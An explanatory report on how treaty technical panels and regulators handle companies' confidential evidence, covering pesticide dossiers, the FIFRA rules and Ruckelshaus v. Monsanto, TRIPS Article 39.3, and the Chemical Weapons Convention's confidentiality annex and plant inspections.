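# Confidential business information before treaty technical panels

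## What companies submit in confidence and who may read it

Confidential business information is information that a company keeps secret because competitors could profit from it, such as process details, formulas, unpublished test data and customer lists. It becomes relevant to treaties whenever governments agree to act on something that companies understand better than governments do, because much of the information governments need is in company files. For example, states that want to phase out a hazardous chemical need to know how toxic it is and which manufacturers cannot yet do without it, and states that have promised not to subsidise their shipyards need to know what those shipyards pay for materials.

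The parties to a treaty are the states and regional organisations, such as the European Union, that it binds. They often leave the first judgement of evidence to a technical panel, a group of experts that advises or reports to them. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, has such a panel, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee. Governments nominate its 31 members, all experts in assessing or managing chemicals, and each region has a fixed number of seats, as the Convention's *POPRC Members* sets out. Any party may propose a chemical for control. The committee checks the proposal against screening criteria and, if the chemical passes, invites parties and observers (bodies that attend without being parties) to send information for a risk profile, according to the Convention's *Overview and Mandate*.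 It then evaluates possible controls and makes a recommendation to the conference of the parties, which decides.

Submissions in response to such an invitation can have large financial consequences. After Norway and the European Union nominated two flame retardants, the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advised manufacturers to work out whether their data could support an exemption. The EU imports between 10,000 and 100,000 tons of one of the two chemicals each year.

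### Why the evidence belongs to the company

The fullest evidence about a product is usually its dossier, the studies and data that a company files in support of it. The European Union's approval of pesticides is the clearest example of how companies produce a dossier, although the EU authorities apply EU law and are not a treaty panel. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes the steps. A company typically pays an outside laboratory to test its substance. The laboratory runs the test, interprets the data and writes the report, and the company adds the report to the dossier with its own assessment. One member state's authority evaluates the dossier, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews that evaluation with national experts, and the European Commission decides with the support of the member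 states.

Few groups other than the companies could afford to produce the same evidence. One example is the test for developmental neurotoxicity, or harm to the developing brain. Laboratory staff dose groups of female rats every day through pregnancy and nursing, then measure the offspring's brain layers, activity, startle reflex, learning and memory. The test is expensive and uses many animals, and by a 2020 estimate that Mie and Rudén cite, laboratories had tested only about 165 chemicals this way. An academic group is unlikely to repeat the work on a commercial weedkiller just to check the maker's result.

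Companies guard this material for several reasons, chiefly competition. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson distinguish a firm's intellectual property, such as recipes, formulas and product development data, from operating details such as production costs, market share and customer lists. A rival who learns either can get to market sooner or sell more cheaply. A rival could also use a firm's test data to win approval for its own version of a product without paying for the tests. Article 39.3 of the TRIPS agreement, the world trade treaty on intellectual property, therefore obliges governments to protect undisclosed test data on medicines and farm chemicals against unfair commercial use. Governments must also keep such data from disclosure, with an exception "where necessary to protect the public", according to the text quoted in *TRIPS and disclosure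 of clinical information*.

Espionage is a worry even when the recipient is honest. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. A firm with a bad result also has reason to fear lawsuits as well as competitors. Mie and Rudén note that results companies have suppressed often come to light in American litigation.

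Information is confidential in the sense used here only if competitors could exploit it, so fear of a lawsuit or a ban does not qualify. Outsiders, however, can rarely tell why information is being withheld. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over details of its shipyards' input costs, saying that disclosure would put the yards at a disadvantage. Carnegie and Carson write that the European Union and third countries could not tell whether the costs were truly sensitive or whether South Korea was avoiding proof of its own wrongdoing.

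### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson use the term "disclosure dilemma" for cases where sharing information would help its holder, by clearing its name or proving a rival's breach, but would also let others adapt in ways that hurt it. The choice is easy when only one of these is true. A firm publishes harmless data that clear it and withholds sensitive data that would gain it nothing.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why redaction, the removal of passages from a document before others may read it, often fails. The sensitive details may be the ones needed to reach a judgement, as when a subsidy case depends on a single firm's contracts with its suppliers. The submitter (the company, party or observer that gives the information) also has a stake in the outcome, so readers discount claims it makes without showing the evidence.

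Carnegie and Carson propose submitting the material in confidence to the international body alone. Its staff store the material securely, test whether it supports the claim, and publish a conclusion without the details. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its inspecting organisation to protect what it learns about civil and military facilities. Carnegie and Carson also report that leaks are rare at the bodies they studied. That finding rests partly on interviews with practitioners, who have little reason to disclose a breach, but their argument holds even if some material leaks, because a firm will submit once the expected damage falls below the expected gain.

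### Withheld from the panel, the parties or the public

People who complain that evidence is secret may mean different things, depending on who cannot see it. Suppose a firm runs ten tests on a product and three show harm.

| What the firm does | What the panel sees | What the other parties see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only the seven clean tests | Harm in 0 of 7 | Harm in 0 of 7 at most | Harm in 0 of 7 at most |
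| Files all ten under seal | Harm in 3 of 10 | The panel's conclusion | The panel's conclusion |
| Files all ten for the panel and the parties | Harm in 3 of 10 | Harm in 3 of 10 | The panel's conclusion |
| Publishes all ten | Harm in 3 of 10 | Harm in 3 of 10 | Harm in 3 of 10 |

A firm that files only its clean tests withholds evidence from the panel, and the resulting error passes to everyone who relies on the panel's work. Suppose a firm ran ten tests and seven were clean. If it chose seven to file at random, it would have a 1 in 120 chance of choosing exactly the clean ones. The panel cannot make that calculation, because it does not know that there were ten tests. Publishing all seven reports online, in full and unredacted, would still mislead readers, because they would not know about the other three.

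When the firm files all ten tests under seal, the panel can reach a sound conclusion, but the other parties cannot see the evidence. Neither a government whose farmers rely on the product nor one that wants a ban can check whether the panel weighed the three bad results properly. If the parties may read the file, they can check the panel and one another, but the public, including independent scientists who might spot what the officials missed, still cannot read it.

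There is good evidence that some company studies do not reach the authorities. Mie and Rudén searched for 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies of pesticides, all of which companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in the corresponding EU dossiers. Nine (26%) were missing, and they found no justification for any of the omissions, although EU law requires applicants to include the studies they have performed or justify leaving them out. Three of the missing studies influenced EU decisions once the authorities had them. Mie and Rudén judged that four more might have done so, using a deliberately low threshold.

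One of the three concerned abamectin, an insecticide. Its maker, Syngenta, had a study from 2005 and a repeat from 2007. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an international panel, had already used both to set its safety limit when the Austrian authority had to ask Syngenta for them between 2016 and 2018. The EU then lowered its own limits, which may restrict or end some uses, such as those on apples.

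The comparison cannot detect a study that neither authority received, so the 26% figure does not measure the total. It also does not establish motive, because the company applying for renewal was sometimes not the one that had paid for the study, and Mie and Rudén could not determine which of the two had failed to pass it on. Syngenta and Bayer together sponsored six of the nine missing studies, but other companies filed the renewal dossiers for three of those six substances.

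Shutting out independent scientists can let unsupported claims stand, as happened with the influenza drug Tamiflu. For several years its maker, Roche, withheld some of its trial data from researchers who were pooling the evidence. After Roche released the data, the pooled results no longer supported the claim that the drug reduced the risk of serious complications.

The invented example treats "shows harm" as a plain fact, but in practice someone has to interpret the data. In a 2001 study of glyphosate trimesium, one form of the weedkiller glyphosate, young rats in the two higher dose groups were 45 to 72% less active on their fourteenth day of life. The test laboratory dismissed the effect as incidental. The US EPA treated it as real and set its no-effect level for the offspring at the lowest dose (Mie and Rudén, 2022, *What you don't know can still hurt you*). Anyone who had only the laboratory's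 conclusion would have counted the study as showing no harm. When a file is under seal, the other parties are in that position, because the panel can read the study and they can read only a conclusion about it.

### Too little protection and too much

A panel that protects secrets badly is unlikely to receive any. The clearest case in Carnegie and Carson involves a court and state secrets, but the mechanism is the same. In the 1990s the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia needed intelligence to tie leaders to massacres. When Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders learned what others could see and had mass graves dug up and the evidence scattered. American officials withheld much of their own material until the tribunal adopted rules to protect it, then supplied evidence that helped indict Slobodan Milošević. The rules may not fully explain this cooperation, since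 the indictment came in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Washington by then had its own reasons to see him charged.

If a panel keeps too much information confidential, the parties receive a conclusion that nobody outside the panel can check. The Stockholm Convention's *Draft code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2008) acknowledges that marking information as confidential could limit the committee's ability to carry out its mandate. This is a greater problem for poor countries. In September 2026 the review committee of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty under which exporters must inform importing countries about hazardous chemicals, adopted guidance on the insecticide methyl parathion for the parties to consider in April 2027. Developing countries often lack the research data and technical staff to assess such chemicals themselves, according to Down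 To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026), so they depend on the panel's work. Unlike a rich country, a poor one that distrusts a finding based on confidential data cannot commission its own study, so it has to accept the finding or ignore it.

Stronger confidentiality protections do not by themselves stop a company from running ten tests and submitting only seven. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge the same limit for governments, which can still disclose selectively under a confidentiality system.

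### Five questions for any set of rules

Arrangements for handling confidential evidence differ in their answers to five questions.

1. Who may designate information as confidential? Designation is the act of marking information as confidential, and the right to do so. That right may lie with the submitter, with its government or with the panel. A submitter who decides alone, and need not give reasons, has every incentive to mark too much.

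2. What may never be confidential? Under the Stockholm Convention, for example, information on health and safety may not be. Applied to the ten tests, such a rule would open the three harmful results and still protect the formula. The line is hard to draw within a single document, because a toxicity report may describe the composition of the tested batch a few pages before it describes the dead animals.

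3. Who may read it? The circle may take in panel members, the treaty's permanent staff, other governments or outside experts. A submitter may fear one reader in particular, such as a panel member whom a competitor's government nominated.

4. What may the panel say publicly on the strength of it? It may publish a bare verdict, a reasoned one, or a non-confidential summary, which is a version of the secret material written so that everyone may read it. The less it publishes, the more its conclusion depends on its reputation for impartial judgement.

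5. What follows if the submitter withholds it? Perhaps nothing. The panel may decide on what it has, the authorities may refuse the application, or the panel may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding against a party because that party refused to supply evidence it holds.

Companies can be penalised for withholding evidence only if someone knows it exists. Mie and Rudén point out that EU authorities have had no systematic way of knowing what an applicant left out of its dossier. Since March 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission or carry out for a pesticide application. Officials can compare the dossier with that list. In the invented case, they would find ten studies on the list and seven reports in the dossier.

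## Pesticide safety studies as company property, 1963 to 1994

An authority that finds a study through a register and obtains it must still decide who may read the study and whether to rely on it to approve a rival's product. Pesticide regulators took decades to learn to separate those two decisions. Over the same period, governments came to treat safety studies as the property of the companies that had paid for them.

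### The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues

The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues is an expert panel that two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), have convened since 1963. Its members estimate how much of a pesticide people can safely consume and how much remains on food when farmers use it as directed. They advise the Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, where governments negotiate international limits on residues in food.

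Each round of reviews starts with a call for data. For the 2025 meeting, the agencies issued a list of substances in October 2024. According to FAO, the list draws on recommendations from the Codex committee and earlier expert meetings, and on direct requests from governments, other organisations and producers of substances that the panel has already evaluated. A manufacturer can therefore ask for a new review of its own product.

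The panel expects the full study reports. An FAO manual on submitting residue data warns that summaries do not replace the panel's own review of the individual studies, and adds that reports written for American or European authorities are generally acceptable. The agencies' sister committee on food additives and contaminants works similarly. *Food Contaminants*, WHO's 2026 call for data for that committee, requests results down to the individual animal. It promises to safeguard unpublished confidential studies, use them only for the evaluation and publish summaries.

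FAO and WHO's *Pesticide residues in food* (2025), the report of the 2024 meeting, states that the experts may reuse text and tables from a company's dossier if these agree with the original study, but may not reuse the company's conclusions. This guards against a panel adopting a laboratory's convenient reading of its own results. But a reader without the study cannot check that a reused table agrees with it.

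The reports also carry a notice for the national authorities that register pesticides, or license them for sale. According to this notice, FAO's *Use of JMPR reports and evaluations by registration authorities*, most of the panel's evaluations rest on unpublished proprietary data. An authority should therefore not register a product on the basis of an evaluation unless the owner of the data has authorised this, or the authority has received the data from the owner or from someone with the owner's permission. An earlier version of the notice differs only in small points of wording, and the report of the 2024 meeting still lists a notice with the same title.

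A generic manufacturer might, for example, offer the panel's published evaluation as proof of safety when it wants to sell an old weedkiller in a country with few toxicologists. Under the notice, officials there may read the evaluation but should not approve the product on that evidence alone. The panel only advises, so national law decides whether officials must follow the notice.

The panel has a practical reason to defend the owners. Nemajovsky (1989) argues that international regulation depends largely on individual firms being willing to submit proprietary data. A company would have good reason to stop sending studies if its submission helped rivals win approval around the world.

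### The American pesticide statute

In the United States, Congress had to settle by law a question that the Joint Meeting handled with a notice. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) dates from 1947 and requires companies to register pesticides before selling them. According to the Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the original act prohibited disclosure of product formulas but did not address safety studies. In practice, the Department of Agriculture did not publish the studies.

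The question mattered because a small group of companies invented most active ingredients and many others mixed them into products. *Constitutional Challenges to FIFRA's Use and Disclosure Safeguards Yield Mixed Results*, an Environmental Law Reporter article, counts about 1,400 active ingredients in some 40,000 products. Few sellers could afford to enter the market if each had to repeat the safety tests, but letting them use the inventor's tests for free would make the inventor pay for its competitors' approvals.

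Congress first tried to solve this in 1972. It allowed EPA, which had taken over the work, to use one company's data in judging another's application if the applicant offered to pay. It also let companies mark material as trade secrets or commercial information, and EPA could neither publish the protected material nor use it for a rival without consent. Congress did not define these terms, and EPA argued that they covered little beyond formulas and manufacturing processes. In a series of lawsuits, companies persuaded courts that safety studies could be trade secrets too, which kept EPA from disclosing much of the evidence behind its decisions.

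In 1978 Congress set separate rules for who could rely on a study and who could read it. The reliance rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, give a company ten years of exclusive use for data supporting the first registration of a new active ingredient. For fifteen years after submission, a newcomer may rely without permission on other data, or on the same data once exclusivity ends, if it offers compensation. If the companies cannot agree on a price, either may start binding arbitration, and EPA does not delay the registration in the meantime. EPA must deny or cancel the registration of a newcomer that refuses to take part, and an original company that refuses loses its right to payment.

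Suppose a company submits its studies in 1998 and EPA registers the new pesticide in 2000. Rivals need the company's permission to rely on those studies until 2010. From 2010 to 2013 they need only offer to pay, and after that they may rely on the studies for free. If the company submits another study in 2008 to keep its registration in force, rivals must offer to pay for that one until 2023. Congress has since allowed up to three more years of exclusivity for companies that register minor uses. A newcomer can now cite all the relevant data in the agency's files or pick individual studies, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*.

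The law does not set the amount a newcomer must pay. Nemajovsky describes a dispute, still unsettled in 1989, over whether it should be a share of the testing costs, a sum based on market share, or the value of reaching the market sooner. A share of the testing costs could be modest, while payment for early entry could take much of what the newcomer hoped to earn.

The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes the methods and results of safety and environmental tests on registered pesticides available to the public. It exempts manufacturing and quality control processes, methods for measuring deliberately added inert ingredients, and the identity or percentage of those ingredients. EPA may release the exempted details if disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, but the company gets notice and can go to court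 before the release.

EPA may not knowingly give a company's studies to anyone working for a business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, including American multinationals, unless the owner consents. Anyone who asks to inspect the studies must affirm that they will not pass them to such a business, and EPA tells the owner who has seen them. FIFRA governs only American registrations, so without this restriction a competitor could obtain the studies and submit them to a foreign authority that gives the owner no protection.

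### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Monsanto, a Missouri company that invented and sold pesticides, sued to stop EPA from applying the 1978 rules. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Monsanto argued that if EPA disclosed the studies or used them to review rivals' applications, it would be taking Monsanto's property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids. A federal District Court agreed, finding that the rules gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and barred EPA from applying them.

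The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 1984. It agreed with Monsanto that the data were property to the extent that state law protected them as trade secrets. The Court reasoned that trade secrets resemble other property because an owner can sell them or place them in a trust, and because their value comes from excluding others. To decide whether EPA had taken that property, the Court asked what a company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

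| Date of submission | What the law then promised | If EPA discloses the data or relies on them for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No express promise | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | A taking, if this breaks the promise and arbitration leaves the owner short |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only the limited protection of the 1978 rules | No taking |

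The Court's reasoning about the last period matters most for anyone designing new rules. Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted data after 1978 and received a valuable registration in return, so it could not complain when EPA followed them. It could also have kept a study secret by selling the pesticide only abroad. American law could therefore treat safety data as property and still open them to the public if Congress announced the terms beforehand. For data from the middle period, the Court held that Monsanto could sue for compensation but could not block disclosure or use.

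The Court also said that if a published study reveals harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss does not count as the taking of a trade secret, because customers have learned about the product and competitors have gained no technical advantage.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about data submitted before 1972. She pointed out that a criminal statute had long forbidden officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so companies had every reason to expect secrecy. She also distinguished public disclosure from use inside EPA. Internal use might weaken Monsanto in the American market but would not affect its position abroad. Her objection on the early data is persuasive because the majority barely explained why a promise in the pesticide statute should count for more than a criminal prohibition outside it.

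### Article 39.3 of the TRIPS Agreement

In the 1994 agreement, members of the World Trade Organization accepted a duty to protect test data from disclosure and unfair commercial use. The duty applies only when a government requires undisclosed data before approving a medicine or farm chemical that uses a new chemical entity, and only when producing the data took considerable effort.

The article makes no exception to the duty to prevent unfair commercial use, but it lets governments disclose data in two cases. They may do so where necessary to protect the public, or if they take steps to ensure that the data remain protected against unfair commercial use. The second exception fits the American rules of 1978, under which the public can read a study but rivals need permission or must pay to rely on it.

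Governments disagree about what that duty requires. FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* notes that the agreement does not specify how to protect the data. Some members grant a fixed period of exclusivity, while others do not. Supporters of exclusivity argue that without it a generic maker gains a market from tests it never paid for, and that if the duty only banned leaks, it would add little to the separate duty against disclosure. Opponents answer that an authority judging an application is not engaged in commerce, and that the clause targets dishonest conduct such as theft of a file.

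Cook's *Regulatory Data Protection* explains that ordinary trade secrets law served companies badly because they usually objected to the use of their data, not its disclosure. Officials may approve a second product merely because they know that the first company's studies exist, without opening them again, and it is unclear whether the law counts this as use.

The text supports the view that exclusivity is optional. It sets no period of exclusive use, although American law had included one for sixteen years when governments signed the agreement. That does not settle what counts as fair, and a government could plausibly satisfy both camps by letting rivals pay to rely on the data. Correa's *Protection of Data Submitted for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals* (2002) examines how to implement the article and is meant to help governments write their own policies. The South Centre, an organisation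 of developing countries, published it with WHO's medicines department.

### Copying and secrecy

Companies argued that without protection, rivals could avoid much of the expense of developing a pesticide, and fewer firms would invest in new products. The District Court in the Monsanto case found that development typically took 14 to 22 years, with spending of $5 million to $15 million a year for several of those years, and that an average company tested 20,000 other chemicals for each one it brought to market. Congress accepted part of the argument, but it also wanted to avoid costly duplication of research and to let more firms compete.

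Critics of secrecy also object that outsiders cannot check studies they cannot read. The District Court had thought that EPA's approval and the product label gave the public enough assurance. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much disclosure was right, but observed that publication can be an effective check on EPA's decisions. The glyphosate trimesium study supports the critics, because EPA and the test laboratory interpreted it in opposite ways.

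Governments can largely satisfy both sides by making safety studies public while banning competitors from copying them. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto continued to expand its research and submit data after the new rules of 1978. This is only one company over a few years, while the courts were still deciding whether the rules would stand, but it is evidence against the claim that opening safety studies stops firms from producing them.

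Bans on copying stop at national borders. American officials can ask each visitor to sign an affirmation before inspecting a file, but they cannot screen readers once a study is online. The European Union faced the same problem when it opened its pesticide dossiers. In 1983 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, issued a recommendation that focused on protecting owners' rights in safety data on new chemicals. It later revised the text to address public demands for open review as well. Article 39.3 makes publication safer for companies by obliging other governments to prevent unfair use, but a rival may still rely on a published study in a country that reads the article narrowly.

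## The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules, 1992 to 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993. Since it entered into force in April 1997, international inspectors have had the right to enter private chemical plants. Unlike pesticide companies, which submit studies to get permission to sell their products, the companies that own these plants come under the treaty without having applied for anything.

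The treaty covers industry because many chemicals useful to a weapons maker also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks, dyes and mustard gas. The negotiators sorted such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. According to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority, a state must declare a plant that handles more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, and the plant becomes open to inspection above ten tonnes. For the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

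The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. All the parties meet in its Conference, a smaller Executive Council supervises the organisation between sessions, and a Director-General heads the permanent staff, or Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. An inspection team does much the same job as a technical panel, but it collects the evidence itself instead of waiting for a company to send it.

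### Why the treaty needed a confidentiality annex

Earlier arms control agreements had mostly kept inspectors out of factories. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reviewed them while the chemical talks were still under way. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States refused to open its missile plants to anything more intrusive than monitoring at the gates. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe left out arms factories because France and Britain objected that their plants would be open to inspection while those in North America and Soviet territory east of the Urals stayed closed.

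The nearest precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Its inspectors tracked only plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would have to look for a very large number of substances with a wide range of instruments. Greco reports a widely shared view that the new treaty could pose a greater risk to confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement.

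Chemical companies had reason to worry about confidentiality. A small refinement in a production process can give a chemical firm a significant edge, and a firm in a niche market may depend on a few specialised secrets (Tanzman and Kellman 2000, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*). A chemist walking through the plant may detect such a refinement from the pipe layout or a temperature gauge.

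The negotiators also needed the industry's support, since governments would have to persuade their legislatures to accept the treaty. The main Western industry associations backed it in principle and insisted on protection for business information. In 1989 France proposed gathering the scattered secrecy provisions into a single annex, and the negotiators agreed. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the resulting Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles.

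Greco also saw a danger in too much secrecy. The nuclear agency had a good record of protecting information, but by 1991 critics wanted it to tell the public more, because people will not trust an inspection system whose results they never see.

### What the trial inspections taught the drafters

Before settling the convention's text, governments held trial inspections at facilities on their own territory and reported the results to the negotiating conference in Geneva. According to Greco's summary, several of these trials showed that confidentiality disputes were resolved quickly when inspectors and site staff cooperated. This was a reason to choose plants at random, since staff are more likely to cooperate with a visit that implies no accusation.

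Britain ran four trials at military sites with a method it called random selective access, in which inspectors choose a sample of the places they want to see and the rest stay closed. Britain concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store effectively without learning its secrets. Other trials showed that inspectors could use modern instruments to inspect ammunition depots without compromising sensitive information. East Germany proposed that inspectors begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results left doubts, and the United States tested this method in two trials.

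Selective access reduces the chance of catching a violation. Suppose two of a depot's 20 bunkers contain hidden chemical shells. Inspectors who open five bunkers at random have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the two, and opening ten raises the chance to about 76%. The method works better as a deterrent than as proof that a site is clean, because the owner does not know in advance which bunkers the inspectors will open.

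The trials are limited evidence because governments organised them and reported on their own sites, and Britain was promoting the method it had tested. The best-documented cases also involved military secrets. A guard can cover a warhead with a sheet, but a production process runs through a whole building, and the inspectors have come to examine part of that process.

The drafters adopted managed access, in which the inspected side may shroud or close off sensitive items but must still show compliance by other means. In 1991 they had not yet decided who would make the final decision if the two sides disagreed. They had also sketched four categories of information, including one for papers that may never leave the plant. Greco wanted the categories in the annex itself, as an extra guarantee to the parties, but the negotiators left the classification system for the Conference to approve. A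 preparatory commission had a full draft by June 1995, and the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality dates from May 1997.

### The duty to ask for little, and the right to designate

The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, opens with the OPCW's own obligations. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work, and must specify that information as precisely as possible. It must take as little confidential material as possible away from a plant. Where it can, it must store the material in a form that does not directly identify the facility, and the policy calls for a coding system to do this.

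Information becomes confidential when either a state or the Director-General designates it as such. A state may, without giving reasons, designate information it supplied about itself. The Director-General may designate information if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state concerned or the working of the treaty.

The policy, in the current text that OPCW (2017) issued, lists four considerations for the Director-General to weigh. Two of them favour secrecy:

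- the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a firm, an individual, the treaty or the OPCW;
- the selective advantage that disclosure could give to one person, state or firm over others.

The Director-General must weigh these factors against the needs of effective verification and the benefits of telling the public how the treaty works. The test of selective advantage covers cases in which harm to the owner is hard to demonstrate. If a customer list reaches one competitor, that competitor can approach the customers, but the owner may never be able to trace a lost order to the leak. A state "could" consider the same factors when it designates its own information, but it has no duty to.

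Confidential information then receives one of three levels.

| Level | Expected effect of unauthorised disclosure | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to the treaty, a state or a firm | A plant's annual declaration, if its government considers it this sensitive |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished technical information about a production process |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | A detailed list of customers with the quantities each one bought |

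The line between prejudice and substantial damage is open to dispute, and the policy lets the state that supplies the information choose the level. Annual declarations appear among the examples at all three levels, so one government may give its lowest mark to a form that another gives its highest. Nobody may lower or remove the mark without the supplying state's written consent, and the mark lasts indefinitely unless that state sets a time limit. If a document arrives unmarked but looks sensitive, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and asks the state to confirm or change it.

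The Conference amended the policy in 2005 and 2017 but left the rules on designation almost exactly as drafted in 1995. Some of the visible changes update the text to match practice. The draft in the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) gave disks, tapes and diskettes as examples of computer material, while the current text covers any storage medium. The draft required high standards of integrity from staff members, and the policy now requires them from consultants and other contractors too.

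### Who may read the information

A document's classification level determines how carefully people must store, copy and carry it, but a high level does not by itself reduce the number of readers. Access depends on a separate rule, the need-to-know principle. Nobody in the OPCW is entitled to read a confidential document because of rank, and staff members may read one only if they need it for specific duties. For Highly Protected material, a senior official must set out each person's access in writing, case by case.

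Other precautions make it possible to trace a leak. The Secretariat records who has seen each item and when. A staff member who wants to copy a Highly Protected document normally needs the consent of a senior colleague, and must number and log the copies.

The Secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement, according to OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. When the treaty entered into force, the Secretariat had to send every party the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A government could therefore check whether a proposed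 inspector had worked for a competitor of one of its chemical firms.

Each employee signs a secrecy agreement. Greco, describing the draft, notes that employees must keep silent even after they leave the organisation. Outside laboratories that analyse samples must also sign agreements.

Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only during a visit may stay under lock and key at the plant, so the most sensitive papers may never reach The Hague. The Secretariat then doesn't have to classify or store these documents and can't lose them, but the inspectors must still treat what they have read as Highly Protected.

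### One inspection of a plant with a secret catalyst

A hypothetical example shows how these rules fit together. A plant makes 40 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical for ink manufacturers. It relies on a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The owner has never patented the recipe, because a patent would publish it. The OPCW has never visited the plant.

The inspectors come to check that the plant's activities match its declaration, that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting its product to weapons. India's National Authority describes how a visit proceeds. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, with a list of the inspectors and their equipment. The visit lasts no more than 96 hours, and government escorts accompany the team throughout. It begins with a briefing of up to three hours, in which the hosts describe the plant,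 its safety rules and its restrictions on access. The annex allows the state to use this briefing to point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the purpose of the visit.

The inspectors then follow the chemicals through the plant. The areas open to them may include the stores where raw materials arrive, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the pipes leading to storage, and the places where staff handle waste and substandard product. They also compare records. Suppose the plant declared 40 tonnes of product and makes 0.8 tonnes from each tonne of its main raw material. Buying 50 tonnes of that material would account for the declared amount. If the plant had bought 60 tonnes, the inspectors would ask what happened to the other ten.

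This calculation does not use the catalyst recipe, but it does use the figure of 0.8, from which a rival chemist could infer how well the catalyst works. The plant can let the inspectors read the production records and a process flow diagram in an office on the site, then lock the documents away again.

The difficulty comes when an inspector notices a pipe running into the reactor from a locked room. Staff prepare the catalyst there, and the room is not normally open to inspectors. The inspectors cannot ignore it, because a plant that was cheating might use such a room to make something the Convention forbids.

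For an inspection without a facility agreement, the Indian manual tells escorts to consider such a request under the rules of managed access. The negotiators wrote those rules for challenge inspections, which one state demands when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts by other means.

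In this example, the staff tape over the labels on the drums and switch off the screen that displays mixing temperatures. Two inspectors enter and see one small tank and no equipment for making or storing a product in quantity. They test a sample from the tank for Schedule 1 chemicals, using an instrument that shows only whether any are present. They can then answer the question that made them ask for access without learning the recipe.

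The policy also covers what inspectors might carry out by accident. Dust on a boot or in an air filter could reveal the catalyst's composition, so the policy treats clothing and equipment as possible sources of information. The state may ask inspectors to change their clothes, leave personal items outside the room or clean their instruments. If part of an instrument holds information unrelated to the treaty, that part can stay at the plant, or as a last resort the whole instrument can. The state must not abuse these procedures or use them to delay the inspection.

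The team's report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspectors must finish reviewing their preliminary findings with the plant and the escorts within 24 hours of the inspection. The state receives copies of what they have gathered, and information it regards as confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy. But the state cannot keep a fact out of the findings if, after full consultation, the inspectors maintain that it is relevant to compliance. The final rules thus settle a question that the drafters had left open in 1991.

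The inspectors have more power over the report than over access. If the state had refused them entry, they could not have forced it to let them in. The plant would have kept its secret, but the inspectors would have recorded an unresolved ambiguity, and the Secretariat would have taken it up with the government afterwards.

After a first visit, the OPCW and the state can avoid repeating the same argument by concluding a facility agreement, which sets the terms of inspection for a single plant. According to the annex's section on inspections, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the agreement specifies the areas inspectors may enter, where confidential papers stay, how the team takes and analyses samples, which records it may see and what instruments it may use. For the invented plant, the agreement could record the arrangement for the catalyst room.

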